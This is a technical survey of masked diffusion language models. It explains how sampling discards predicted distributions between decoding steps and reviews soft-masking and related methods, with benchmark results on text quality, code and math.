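# The sampling wall in masked diffusion language models and the latent pathways built around it

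## How masked diffusion decoding works and what sampling discards

A masked diffusion language model is a neural network that generates text by filling in blanks. It starts with a row of blanks as long as the finished text. The network predicts a word for every blank at once, a decoding procedure keeps some of the predictions, and the network runs again on the partly filled row. This repeats until no blanks remain. Most language models are instead autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right, one word per run of the network, and base each word only on the words before it. A masked diffusion model can use the context on both sides of a blank, and it can fill several blanks per run, which could make generation faster.

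Each run of the network passes only the partly filled row to the next. The network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each blank, but the procedure discards nearly all of these numbers. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) called this loss the sampling wall. Six methods from 2025 and 2026 try to carry more information from one run to the next. Three feed back mixtures of words, one passes on a hidden vector, and two run a continuous diffusion process beside the discrete one. The loss is narrower than its name suggests, and defining it exactly helps in judging these methods.

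### Training on masked text

Text enters the network as tokens, which are common words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The GPT-2 vocabulary, which many small research models use, has 50,257 tokens. The first layer turns each token into an embedding, a learned vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and all later layers work on such vectors. A masked diffusion model has one extra token, the mask, with its own embedding. Every mask in a sequence starts with this same embedding, so the network can distinguish masks only by their position.

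Much of the later work builds on the recipe in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), whose model, MDLM, is the usual baseline. Each training step takes a text from the training data, picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask independently with probability $1-\alpha_t$. The noise schedule $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, where the text is intact, to 0 at $t=1$, where every token is masked. The common choice is $\alpha_t = 1-t$, so at $t=0.3$ about 30% of the tokens are masked.

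The network reads the damaged text and outputs, for each position, its predicted distribution: a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at a masked position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. Visible positions add nothing, because the model simply copies them. With the schedule above, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,z}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,z_i\ \text{is a mask}} -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

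where $x$ is the true text and $z$ the damaged one. The factor $1/t$ offsets the fact that a large $t$ produces more masks, and it makes the whole expression an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states the same recipe without the weight. The difference matters less than it may seem: Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, showed that any set of positive weights leads to the same optimum if the network has unlimited capacity.

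Training masks tokens at random, regardless of what they are, and the network processes each masked text in isolation, with no earlier step to build on.

### Generation, one step at a time

Generation runs time backwards, from $t=1$ to $t=0$, in $T$ steps. One denoising step takes the sequence from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$. The network reads the whole sequence and produces a predicted distribution for every position. Tokens already in place stay as they are. A mask stays a mask with probability

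$$\frac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t}$$

and otherwise gives way to a token that the sampler draws from the predicted distribution at that position. The fraction is Bayes' rule applied to the masking process: among the tokens hidden at time $t$, it is the share that the process had already hidden by time $s$. For the schedule $\alpha_t = 1-t$ it reduces to $s/t$.

In this example, a model decodes four words in three steps, given a prompt for a sentence about someone's breakfast. The squares stand for masks, and the probabilities are invented.

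| Step | Chance that a mask stays | Sequence going in | Sequence coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ tea |
| 2 | 1/2 | □ □ □ tea | she □ green tea |
| 3 | 0 | she □ green tea | she drank green tea |

In step 1 the network's input is the prompt and four masks. For the last position it predicts "tea" with probability 0.51 and "coffee" with 0.49. For the second position it predicts "drank" with 0.40 and "made" with 0.35, with the rest spread over other verbs. The sampler then replaces each mask with probability 1/3. Suppose it replaces only the last one and draws "tea". In step 2 the network recomputes all its predictions from an input that now contains three masks and "tea", and the sampler happens to fill the first and third positions, with "she" and "green". In step 3 the sampler must replace the remaining mask. With "she" and "green" now in the input, the network gives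 "drank" a probability of 0.70, and the sampler draws it.

Each position is equally likely to open in any of the three steps. The chance is 1/3 in the first step, 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 in the second, and 1/3 in the third. We use this later to count wasted steps.

A token that has replaced a mask is a committed token, and in standard decoding it never changes. A position that is still masked after a step is a retained mask. The committed tokens and retained masks together make up the visible partial sequence, shown in the right-hand column of the table. Large models often instead fill a set number of masks per step, at the positions where the network is most confident. Some decoders also allow a committed token to turn back into a mask. Each step still passes only a row of tokens and masks to the next.

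### The sampling wall and its two halves

In the example, step 1 passed three masks and the word "tea" to step 2, but discarded the probabilities for "coffee" (0.49) and "drank" (0.40).

Jo and colleagues define the wall using an example with a two-token vocabulary. In one case the network predicts [0.49, 0.51], and in another [0.20, 0.80]. If the sampler draws the second token both times, the next step receives the same input, even though the first prediction was nearly even and the second favored that token four to one. They describe this as a rich distribution collapsing into a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen token.

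In that example the token was committed, so the chosen candidate at least carries over to the next step. At every position that stays masked, the same step discards the whole predicted distribution. Even after fifty steps of increasingly confident predictions, such a position enters the next step with the same embedding it had at the start.

Retained masks also account for almost all of the discarded distributions. With $L$ tokens and $T$ steps the network makes on average $L(T+1)/2$ predictions at masked positions. For 1,024 tokens and 1,024 steps that comes to 524,800, of which 1,024 end in a committed token. (Many of the others are duplicates, for a reason that the next part explains, so the count overstates the variety of what disappears.)

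The distribution behind a committed token is also harder to use. Standard decoding can't revise "tea" once it is committed, so the remaining words have to fit it even if "coffee" was almost as likely. A record of that close decision is more useful in a decoder that can reopen committed tokens. At a retained mask, the sampler has yet to choose a token, and the earlier prediction can inform that choice.

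The remedies differ in which positions they cover. Methods that blend the likeliest tokens into the mask embedding affect only positions that remain masked, because committed tokens are fed back in as ordinary tokens. Methods that pass on a hidden vector for every position also cover committed tokens, and the vector holds more than a distribution over the vocabulary. *MetaState* (2026) emphasizes the loss of the network's continuous activations, which sampling discards at every step, and calls the problem an "Information Island". *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) treats the two names as labels for the same collapse.

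### Idle steps

Jo and colleagues argue that the sampling wall leads to steps that make no progress and predictions that swing back and forth. The evidence linking these problems to the wall is weaker than the evidence that they occur.

An idle step unmasks no tokens and so leaves the sequence unchanged. In *Beyond Masked and Unmasked*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that an average of 37% of 1,024 steps were idle over ten runs. In 512 texts of 1,024 tokens each generated by MDLM, Jo and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 idle steps in runs of 256 steps, 69 in runs of 512, and 376 in runs of 1,024.

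These figures follow from the schedule. Each position opens in any given step with probability $1/T$, as in the four-word example. The chance that none of 1,024 positions opens in a given step is therefore $(1-1/T)^{1024}$, and the expected number of idle steps in a run is

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)^{1024}$$

| Steps | Idle steps counted by Jo and colleagues | Idle steps expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
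| 256 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 512 | 69 | 69 |
| 1,024 | 376 | 377 |

The match means that the sampling wall is not needed to explain the idle steps, in which no token changes. The formula includes no property of the network. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that whether a mask is replaced in a given interval does not depend on the network, which only determines the token that replaces it. A network with perfect predictions would idle just as often under this sampler. So would a network with a carried state, but that state could keep changing while the tokens stay the same, which is how Jo and colleagues hope to use these steps.

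Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) had in effect already published this formula in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*. They derived the expected number of steps that need a run of the network, $n(1-(1-1/n)^l)$ for $n$ steps and $l$ tokens, which is the total minus the idle steps. They wanted this number because the sampler can skip the network on idle steps. If the network does not take the time as an input, as in MDLM, an unchanged sequence produces an unchanged output, and the sampler can reuse the stored one. At 1,024 steps and tokens, this saves a bit over a third of the runs when generating one text at a time. Zheng and colleagues extended the formula to a batch of texts that share each run of the network, where the sampler can skip a step only if every text is idle at once. By their formula, with eight texts this happens about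 once in every three generations of 1,024 steps each.

Decoders that fill a fixed number of masks per step have no idle steps. Zheng and colleagues built one that is faithful to the original process. It samples the time when the next mask will open, skips to that time, and fills one mask chosen at random, so it needs exactly as many steps as there are tokens. Chao and colleagues instead write each token as a short string of sub-tokens and mask those separately, so that a position can be partly revealed. With more sub-tokens, fewer steps pass without any of them opening. By the formula above, two sub-tokens per token would reduce the idle steps from 377 to about 138.

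### Oscillating predictions

Evidence for the other symptom comes from a much larger model. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. At every denoising step, they recorded the answer the model would give if it had to fill all remaining masks at once. They then compared the share of questions whose final answer was correct with the share for which a correct answer appeared at any step, which they call the ever-pass rate.

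On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, 68.5% of final answers were correct with 128-token outputs, but 80.5% of questions had a correct answer at some step during decoding. In one example, the model had the correct result, 25, at step 55 of 64 but ended with 2. This is called temporal oscillation, and the gap appeared on all four benchmarks tested. In standard decoding, an answer can change this way only while some position it depends on is still masked, so the correct answers were lost when tentative predictions at positions that remained masked changed between steps. Carrying state from one step to the next could help most with this half of the sampling wall.

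The 12-point gap on GSM8K is an upper bound on the possible gain, because the ever-pass rate credits a question if any of up to 64 intermediate answers is right, and someone without the answer key cannot tell which one to stop at. When Wang and colleagues took a weighted vote over the intermediate answers, favouring later steps, accuracy rose by 1.5% on average, far less than that gap. Accuracy also generally rose over the course of a run, so the later revisions did more good than harm.

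Some movement in the predictions is also correct. In the breakfast example, the probability of "drank" rose from 0.40 to 0.70 once "green tea" was visible. When a perfect predictor is given one new token per step, its predictions stay the same on average over the possible draws, but any single draw will move them up or down.

Jo and colleagues hypothesize that the sampling wall causes the harmful part of the instability. Each step has to predict from scratch from whatever the last draw left behind, so an unlucky draw can throw the prediction off. Wang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but one of their results suggests that the wall is at most part of the cause. They trained the model with a reward for keeping its intermediate answers consistent in meaning, without telling it which answers were right, and report an average improvement of 24.7% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the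 solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The retrained model still passed only tokens and masks from step to step, so much of the instability evidently came from learned behavior that training could change without removing the wall.

### What a perfect denoiser would miss

For an ideal network, the discarded probabilities contain no evidence that the next step could have used.

At any step in a run, each earlier partial sequence is the current one with some tokens masked again, so the current sequence contains every token that was visible before. The history adds only the order in which positions were unmasked, which the standard sampler chooses at random, without regard to content. The history therefore gives no information about the missing words beyond what is in the current sequence. This makes the process a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through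 the present one. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) formulates masked diffusion generation this way.

Ou et al. and Zheng et al. each proved that the network's best possible prediction at a masked position is the probability of each token given the visible tokens, regardless of the time or the path by which the sequence got there. In the breakfast example, the old prediction for the verb was made without seeing "tea", so it is worse than the new one, and a perfect denoiser would not need it.

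Real networks are imperfect, and they lose computation between steps. The models in Jo and colleagues' language experiments have twelve Transformer blocks, the layers that mix information between positions. Every step sends the embeddings through these blocks and then discards the result. A position that stays masked for a thousand steps therefore gets a thousand separate twelve-block computations, each starting from the mask embedding, rather than a deeper one. The network has to recompute in each pass whatever it computed about that position in the last. If twelve blocks are too few to infer a token from the visible ones, more steps help only if they commit other tokens that happen to make the inference easier. Carrying state between steps would let each pass start where the last one ended. Jo and colleagues describe the loss similarly, as information that the next step has to reconstruct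 from a limited representation.

A carried state should therefore help most when the visible tokens determine the answer but finding it takes computation, as in an arithmetic puzzle. It should help less when the visible tokens leave several continuations plausible, because more computation can't settle which one is right. It can also do harm, because the carried prediction was made when fewer tokens were visible, and a network that relies on it too heavily could keep an early mistake that a fresh prediction would have corrected.

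The argument assumes that the visible tokens form part of some plausible text. Once the sampler has committed a combination that no writer would produce, the best prediction given those tokens is no longer well defined, and a record of how the combination arose might be useful.

### Tokens drawn in the same step

Such combinations all arise because the sampler draws each token independently from its own distribution when it fills several masks in one step. This cause is separate from the sampling wall.

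Suppose the two missing words in "She flew to □ □" are "Hong Kong" or "Tel Aviv" with equal probability. A perfect network predicts "Hong" and "Tel" at one half each for the first mask, and "Kong" and "Aviv" at one half each for the second. Both distributions are correct, but if the sampler fills both masks in the same step, half of the draws produce "Hong Aviv" or "Tel Kong". Filling the masks in separate steps prevents these mismatches because the network conditions its second prediction on the word already chosen.

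*DiLaDiff* (2026) treats this mismatch between separate draws and the true joint distribution as the reason diffusion models fall short of the promised parallel generation in practice. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) lists it alongside another weakness, that a wrong token stays wrong after it has replaced a mask. The random schedule makes the mismatch more frequent than the number of steps suggests. With 1,024 steps for 1,024 tokens, each token could have its own step, but the calculation that gives the share of idle steps also shows that about 26% of steps fill two or more masks and about 63% of tokens share their step with at least one other. Most tokens that share a step are far apart in the text and have little to do with each other, which limits the errors.

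A carried state does not remove this error directly, because the two half-and-half distributions would reach the next step only after the sampler had already written "Hong Aviv". It could help indirectly if it led the network to settle on one city before the sampler drew either word, since the predictions would then be sharp and the separate draws would agree. A purely deterministic carried state cannot do this from a blank start, because the training loss rewards a probability of one half for each city until something random favours one of them. Random noise in the carried state, or a first committed token elsewhere in the sentence, could make one city more likely.

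### How the results are measured

Four measures recur in the literature on these methods. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An autoregressive model gives this number exactly, while a masked diffusion model gives only an upper bound, from the training loss above. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Sahoo and colleagues report at most 23.21 for MDLM and 17.54 for an autoregressive model with comparable training. Since the bound comes from single predictions on randomly masked text, it gives little information about what happens from one step to the next. Jo and colleagues caution that likelihood alone cannot easily verify whether a method gets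 past the wall.

Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's own texts are to another model, usually GPT-2 Large. Lower is again better, but repetitive text also scores low because it is very predictable. Zheng and colleagues looked at outputs of an earlier masked diffusion model that scored below 15 with about 50,000 steps, and found passages that consisted largely of the word "lane". They traced the fault to rounding. Random numbers in 32-bit precision cannot reach the extreme values that rare tokens need, so the sampler favoured common tokens more than it should have. In a test with 2,048 steps, generative perplexity was 31.24 in 32-bit precision and 126.11 in 64-bit.

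Careful papers therefore also report entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within a text are. Jo and colleagues, who use 64-bit precision for MDLM, report a generative perplexity of 14.88 and an entropy of 5.44 for real OpenWebText pages, 34.40 and 5.57 for their autoregressive model, and 108.94 and 5.64 for MDLM at 1,024 steps. Human text is the least varied of the three by this measure, so a modest fall in entropy is not by itself a sign of trouble.

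MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human texts and scores how closely their distributions match, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. A model that writes the same fluent paragraph every time should score poorly.

The step budget is the number of denoising steps divided by the number of tokens to generate. It is 1 for 1,024 steps and 1,024 tokens, and 1/2 for the LLaDA runs, which used 64 steps for 128 tokens. Any comparison between methods has to account for it, because the sampler has to fill more masks per step when the budget is smaller. For MDLM, Jo and colleagues measured a generative perplexity of 198.72 at a step budget of 1/32, 125.04 at 1/8, 108.94 at 1 and 107.20 at 2. Drawing tokens together causes severe error at the small budgets, while raising the budget beyond 1 brings little improvement.

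Zheng and colleagues' sampler fills one mask at a time, which removes the error from drawing tokens separately. Generative perplexity is still around 100, against less than 40 for an autoregressive model of the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues concede that text, with its natural left-to-right order, may favour the autoregressive model. The rest of the gap has to come from the predictions themselves, which a carried state could improve.

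## Soft-masking: mixing the mask with the likeliest tokens

The most direct way to keep a discarded prediction is to put it into the mask. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed embedding at each retained mask with a soft mask, a vector that mixes the mask embedding with the embeddings of the likeliest tokens from the previous step. The method adds three parameters to the model and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Hersche and colleagues, who work at IBM Research in Zurich and at ETH Zurich, released the paper in October 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

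### The mixing rule

At the end of a denoising step, the decoder decides as usual which masks to fill. Committed tokens enter the next step unchanged. At a retained mask, the input to the next step becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{m} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k} \pi_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the mask embedding and $\mathbf{v}_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The sum runs over the $k$ tokens with the highest probability at that position, and the weights $\pi_i$ are their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the mask gives way to the prediction. It depends on how confident the prediction was:

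$$\lambda = \omega_s\,\sigma\big(\omega_a(-H-\omega_b)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the predicted distribution, $-\sum p\log p$ over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The three $\omega$ are the added parameters, trained together with the model's other weights. $\omega_s$ caps $\lambda$, $\omega_b$ sets the entropy at which $\lambda$ reaches half its cap, and $\omega_a$ sets how sharply $\lambda$ changes around that point.

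Hersche and colleagues chose the starting values by measuring entropies during decoding. About 95% were below 1.5, so they put the midpoint at half that entropy, with $\omega_b=-0.75$, and set $\omega_a=10/1.5\approx 6.67$. They start $\omega_s$ near 0, so the model adds feedback only if it learns to during training. The table below applies these values, with an illustrative $\omega_s$ of 0.8 and $k=3$, to invented probabilities for the masked word in "She parked the □ outside". In the second row, a later step has revealed more of the sentence.

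| Prediction at the mask | Entropy | λ | Input to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| car 0.50, van 0.30, truck 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.893 mask + 0.054 car + 0.032 van + 0.021 truck |
| car 0.93, van 0.04, truck 0.02, other 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.243 mask + 0.711 car + 0.031 van + 0.015 truck |

A confident prediction nearly replaces the mask, while an undecided one leaves it almost unchanged. The midpoint, an entropy of 0.75, corresponds to about two equally likely tokens. With twenty equally likely tokens, the entropy is 3.0 and $\lambda$ falls below a millionth. At these settings, the rule therefore carries almost nothing from the positions where the network is most uncertain, even though their distributions contain the most alternatives.

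If the position stays masked, the rule gives different $\lambda$ values to the two predictions that Jo and colleagues used to define the sampling wall, [0.49, 0.51] and [0.20, 0.80]. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.50, so their $\lambda$ values are 0.48 and 0.67.

A soft mask holds only the latest prediction, but older information can survive indirectly because the network made that prediction with the previous soft mask in its input. The sampler can commit a different token from the one the soft mask favours. In an eight-token generation that Hersche and colleagues traced step by step, one soft mask weighted "search" heavily, and the sampler then committed "word". The visible partial sequence showed only a mask at that position, but because the candidates are ordinary tokens, a program could log them.

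### Two-pass training

Soft masks complicate training because a randomly masked training text has no previous prediction to mix in. Generating that prediction directly would mean starting from a fully masked sequence and running the model up to the time step in question. A single update could then take hundreds of network runs, which would have to happen in sequence because each needs the previous one's output.

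Two-pass training replaces this history with one extra run:

1. Take a text, draw a time $t$, and mask tokens at random, as in standard training.
2. Run the network on the text with plain masks and store its predicted distributions, without learning from them.
3. Build a soft mask at every masked position from the stored distributions.
4. Run the network again on the same text, now with the soft masks.
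5. Compute the usual loss from the second run, and update the network's weights and the three $\omega$.

Each run handles all positions in parallel, and the extra computation per update does not depend on how many steps the model later takes in generation. The recipe comes from *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022), which called it self-conditioning and used it for models that generate images and captions. They fed the first estimate back about half the time and reported that training time increased by less than 25%.

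*Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (Cardei, Ta and Fioretto, 2026) explains why the network does not learn from the first run. If the loss could adjust that run too, training might turn its output into whatever helps the second run most, instead of a faithful prediction of the text. Hersche and colleagues let the loss reach both runs in a variant that mixes the whole vocabulary, where this is mathematically possible. Perplexity did not improve, and training took more computation.

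The stored prediction only approximates what the model will receive during generation. In training, both runs have the same visible tokens, but in generation the carried prediction comes from the previous step, when fewer tokens were visible. *FastDiSS* (2026), on continuous diffusion models for text, explains that the sampler reuses the old prediction because computing a fresh first estimate at every step would double the generation time. The mismatch should be slight when each step adds one token and larger when generation uses fewer steps, because each step then adds several tokens.

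The feedback chain is also much shorter in training than in generation. In training, the first run starts from plain masks, while a late generation step receives soft masks that depend on hundreds of earlier ones. An error that grows over many steps would therefore never show up in the training loss.

How often to use the feedback during training is an open question. Hersche and colleagues got their best perplexity with soft masks in 80% of updates. At 100%, the model became worse at handling plain masks, which it must do in the first step of every generation. Cardei and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results with feedback in every update. Their related method feeds the whole previous distribution into an already trained MDLM through a new layer. At 1,000 steps, generative perplexity was 42.89 for the baseline, 37.04 with feedback in half the updates, 38.37 with three quarters, and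 23.72 with all of them. Hersche and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text, while Cardei and colleagues measured the quality of generated text. The methods also insert the feedback differently, since a soft mask overwrites part of the mask embedding and the new layer supplies the prediction alongside it. Neither difference obviously explains why omitting the feedback from a quarter of the updates raises generative perplexity so much.

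### From plain masks to whole guesses

At $\lambda=0$, the soft mask is a plain mask and the method reduces to standard decoding. Training can always recover this case by driving $\omega_s$ to 0.

With $\lambda=1$ and $k=1$, each retained mask becomes the embedding of the most likely token, so the network receives text with no masks. Uniform diffusion models take similar input. They corrupt text by replacing tokens with random ones, and the network has to identify the wrong tokens. Under soft-masking, the wrong tokens are the network's own earlier predictions, so they tend to be more plausible than random ones. The decoder also still tracks which positions are open and can revise the predictions there at every step, while committed tokens stay fixed. Hersche and colleagues therefore describe intermediate values of $\lambda$ as an interpolation between masked diffusion and a form of uniform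 diffusion that retains the masks.

The rule never reaches this limit because $\sigma$ stays below 1. Keeping some of the mask embedding is useful because it marks the position as open. How much of it a model needs seems to depend on the model's other inputs. In a 169-million-parameter model that takes the time $t$ as an input, training raised $\omega_s$ from near 0 to close to 1. In two seven-billion-parameter models with no time input, $\omega_s$ settled much lower. Hersche and colleagues suggest that, apart from the mask embedding, these models have no cue to how far decoding has progressed or which tokens are masked.

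### A small model trained from scratch

The first experiments use the MDLM recipe, a Transformer with twelve blocks and 169 million parameters trained on OpenWebText for a million updates, or 262 billion tokens. The soft-masked version mixes in the top three tokens. Because two-pass training runs the network twice per update, Hersche and colleagues compare the two versions at equal updates, with a million each, and at equal compute, where the soft-masked model gets half a million updates so that both use the same number of forward passes.

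If anything, the equal-compute comparison puts soft-masking at a disadvantage. The soft-masked model makes half as many updates, so it trains on half as much text. Computing the weight changes for each update takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and by that count the soft-masked model uses about two thirds of the baseline's arithmetic. Measured time is less favourable to soft-masking. In a later experiment with 100,000 updates, training took 139 hours with soft masks and 64 hours without.

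For each setting, Hersche and colleagues generated 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Both versions run the network once per step during generation, so they use about the same amount of computation per text.

| Step budget | MAUVE, plain masks | MAUVE, soft masks, equal compute | MAUVE, soft masks, equal updates | Generative perplexity, plain masks | Generative perplexity, soft masks, equal compute | Generative perplexity, soft masks, equal updates |
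|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.017 | 0.143 | 0.155 | 60.02 | 41.08 | 39.61 |
| 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.417 | 0.383 | 54.95 | 31.97 | 30.74 |
| 1/2 | 0.036 | 0.498 | 0.535 | 52.36 | 27.36 | 26.12 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 50.46 | 24.63 | 23.53 |

With 128 steps, the soft-masked model scores better on both measures than the baseline does with 1,024. Extra steps hardly help the baseline, while the soft-masked model's generative perplexity falls by about 40% between the fewest steps tested and the most. This is what one would expect if each step could build on the last.

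The sampler drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This cut-off lowers generative perplexity by itself, which is probably one reason the baseline here scores about 50 when Jo and colleagues measured 109 for MDLM. Both versions use the cut-off, so it does not explain the gap between them. Reduced variety could explain a little of that gap. At a step budget of 1, entropy fell from 5.450 to 5.357 with equal updates, slightly below that of real pages. But MAUVE should fall when variety is lost, and it rose at every budget.

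The gains carry over to ReMDM, a decoder that can turn committed tokens back into masks. At a step budget of 1, MAUVE rose from 0.411 to 0.774 with equal updates, just above the 0.760 reported in earlier work for an autoregressive model with the same architecture. At a budget of 1/2, generative perplexity fell to 10.85, well below the 14.8 of real text, while MAUVE dropped to 0.511. Hersche and colleagues attribute this to low diversity in the output, which the plain-mask model also showed at that budget, and suggest that the decoder's settings need tuning.

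Perplexity on held-out text improved much less, from at most 23.21 for the published MDLM to 21.47 with equal updates and 22.36 with equal compute. The soft-masked figures come from two runs of the network per prediction, against one for the baseline. Both runs have the same visible tokens, so the soft masks give the second run no new information about the hidden words. They let it build on the first run's computation, as if the network had 24 blocks instead of twelve, with the second half reusing the weights of the first. The improvement therefore supports the view that the models lack computation more than information. However, it was measured with two runs at every step, whereas in generation the model runs once per step and relies on the older prediction.

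### Adding soft masks to a trained model

Hersche and colleagues also tested whether soft-masking can be adopted without training a model from scratch. They took the released MDLM, already trained for a million updates, and trained it for up to 100,000 more with soft masks. A control received the same extra training with plain masks, and they repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Perplexity fell from 23.14 to 21.63 with soft masks and to 22.88 in the control, so about 1.25 of the 1.51 points came from soft-masking rather than extra training.

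Soft masks also improved the generated text. At a step budget of 1/2, MAUVE was 0.032 for the control, 0.200 with soft masks and half the updates, and 0.232 with soft masks and all of them. Generative perplexity at a budget of 1 fell from 50.63 to 35.81. In this experiment, entropy was slightly higher with soft masks at every budget, so repetition does not explain the lower generative perplexity. At a budget of 1 with the full number of updates, MAUVE was unstable across seeds, averaging 0.211 with a standard deviation of 0.145.

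The adapted model has a perplexity of 21.63, almost as good as the 21.47 of the model trained from scratch. But it generates much worse text, with a MAUVE of 0.211 at a budget of 1, compared with 0.602 for the model trained from scratch. Evidently, two models can predict words almost equally well after one round of feedback and still generate text of very different quality after hundreds of rounds.

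Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), an outside group, repeated the adaptation on a smaller scale in *Lost in Interpolation*. They argue for mixing along the surface of a sphere instead of a straight line, and they trained the same released model for 7,000 updates with the original rule as one of their baselines. At 64 steps, generative perplexity was 82.58 with the original rule and 87.25 with plain masks, while MAUVE was nearly the same (0.0091 and 0.0086). The results point in the same direction as those of Hersche and colleagues, but the effect is small after so few updates.

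### Code and mathematics at seven billion parameters

Dream-7B and Dream-Coder-7B are masked diffusion models with seven billion parameters, adapted from autoregressive Qwen2.5 models. Hersche and colleagues fine-tuned both for 33,500 updates of eight examples each, training only a small set of added weights in the attention layers and the three $\omega$. They used soft masks in half the updates, with $k=1$ for the code tests. The control again had the same fine-tuning with plain masks, and every figure is an average over five seeds.

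HumanEval has 164 Python problems, and the MBPP test set has 500 simpler ones. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add more test cases. Outputs were up to 768 tokens long for HumanEval and 512 for MBPP. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the control, in percentage points.

| Model | Step budget | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder-7B | 1/4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +7.3 | +4.8 |
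| Dream-Coder-7B | 1/2 | +3.4 | +3.3 | +6.4 | +3.2 |
| Dream-Coder-7B | 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Dream-7B | 1/4 | +5.8 | +7.1 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| Dream-7B | 1/2 | +5.3 | +4.3 | +5.3 | +15.1 |
| Dream-7B | 1 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

The 15.1-point gain is large partly because the control is weak. On MBPP+ at a budget of 1/2, Dream-7B scored 45.8% before any fine-tuning, 39.6% after fine-tuning with plain masks, and 54.7% with soft masks. The gain over the original model is therefore 8.9 points. Dream-Coder-7B's 4.8-point gain on MBPP+ at a budget of 1/4 disappears in this comparison, because the original and soft-masked models both score 29.4%. The smallest gains, such as the 1.0 and 0.5 points on HumanEval and HumanEval+, are within the variation between seeds.

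Even so, all sixteen changes at the two smaller budgets are positive. Dream-7B also loses accuracy consistently at the full budget, and its drop on HumanEval+ from 53.0% to 50.0% is well outside the spread across seeds. At that budget the decoder fills one token per step, so the network already runs several hundred times, with a new visible token before each run. A carried prediction may help less there, and an outdated one can still cause errors. However, Dream-Coder-7B did not lose accuracy under the same procedure, and the experiments do not show why the two models differ.

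Soft masks recover only part of the accuracy lost by using fewer steps. On HumanEval, halving the number of steps lowers Dream-Coder-7B's score with plain masks from 75.7% to 53.8%, and soft masks raise it to 57.2%.

In an appendix, Hersche and colleagues repeat the code tests with equal compute by halving the number of training updates for the soft-masked models. Some gains remain, such as 14.0 points for Dream-7B on MBPP+ at a budget of 1/2. Others shrink or disappear. Dream-Coder-7B's gain on MBPP at the same budget falls from 6.4 points to zero. The soft-masked models also trained on half as many examples, so the smaller gains could be due to less training with soft masks or to less data.

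The gains on mathematics were mostly smaller than those on code, although a carried state should help most in mathematics. Dream-7B with $k=3$ gained 2.8 points on GSM8K at a budget of 1/4, 2.9 at 1/2 and 1.1 at the full budget. On Math-500, a harder set of 500 problems, it gained 2.5 points at each of the smaller budgets and lost 1.3 at the full one. These results don't suggest that soft masks help more on problems that need more computation.

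### How much of the distribution is worth carrying

The experiments with $k$ suggest that most of the predicted distribution can be left out with little loss. In the 169M model, perplexity improved as $k$ went from 1 to 3, but only marginally from 3 to 5. Mixing in the whole vocabulary, with a learned temperature that controls how sharply the weights favour the likeliest tokens, improved it slightly further but took more memory and computation.

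Hersche and colleagues tested soft-masking on Dream-7B with different values of $k$, using two code and two mathematics benchmarks at three step budgets. Accuracy averaged over the twelve tests was 46.5% for the plain-mask control, 48.5% with $k=1$, 48.7% with $k=3$, 48.6% with $k=5$, 47.9% with $k=10$, and 47.8% with the whole vocabulary. Each figure comes from a single seed, which is not enough to rank $k=1$, $3$ and $5$. On HumanEval at the full step budget, the $k=1$ configuration scored 60.4% in this test but averaged 57.8% over five seeds.

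With $k=1$, each retained mask carries only the likeliest token and one number for confidence. If that gives nearly all the benefit, the network mainly needs to keep its current top prediction rather than the less likely tokens.

### The first steps and the cost of the rest

To find out when the feedback matters, Hersche and colleagues switched it off for parts of decoding, without retraining the models. They ran Dream-7B at a step budget of 1/4 with $k=3$ and again averaged the results over five seeds.

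| Steps with soft masks | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | Math-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 19.0 | 27.0 | 59.5 | 17.3 | 30.7 |
| All | 24.8 | 30.8 | 62.3 | 19.8 | 34.4 |
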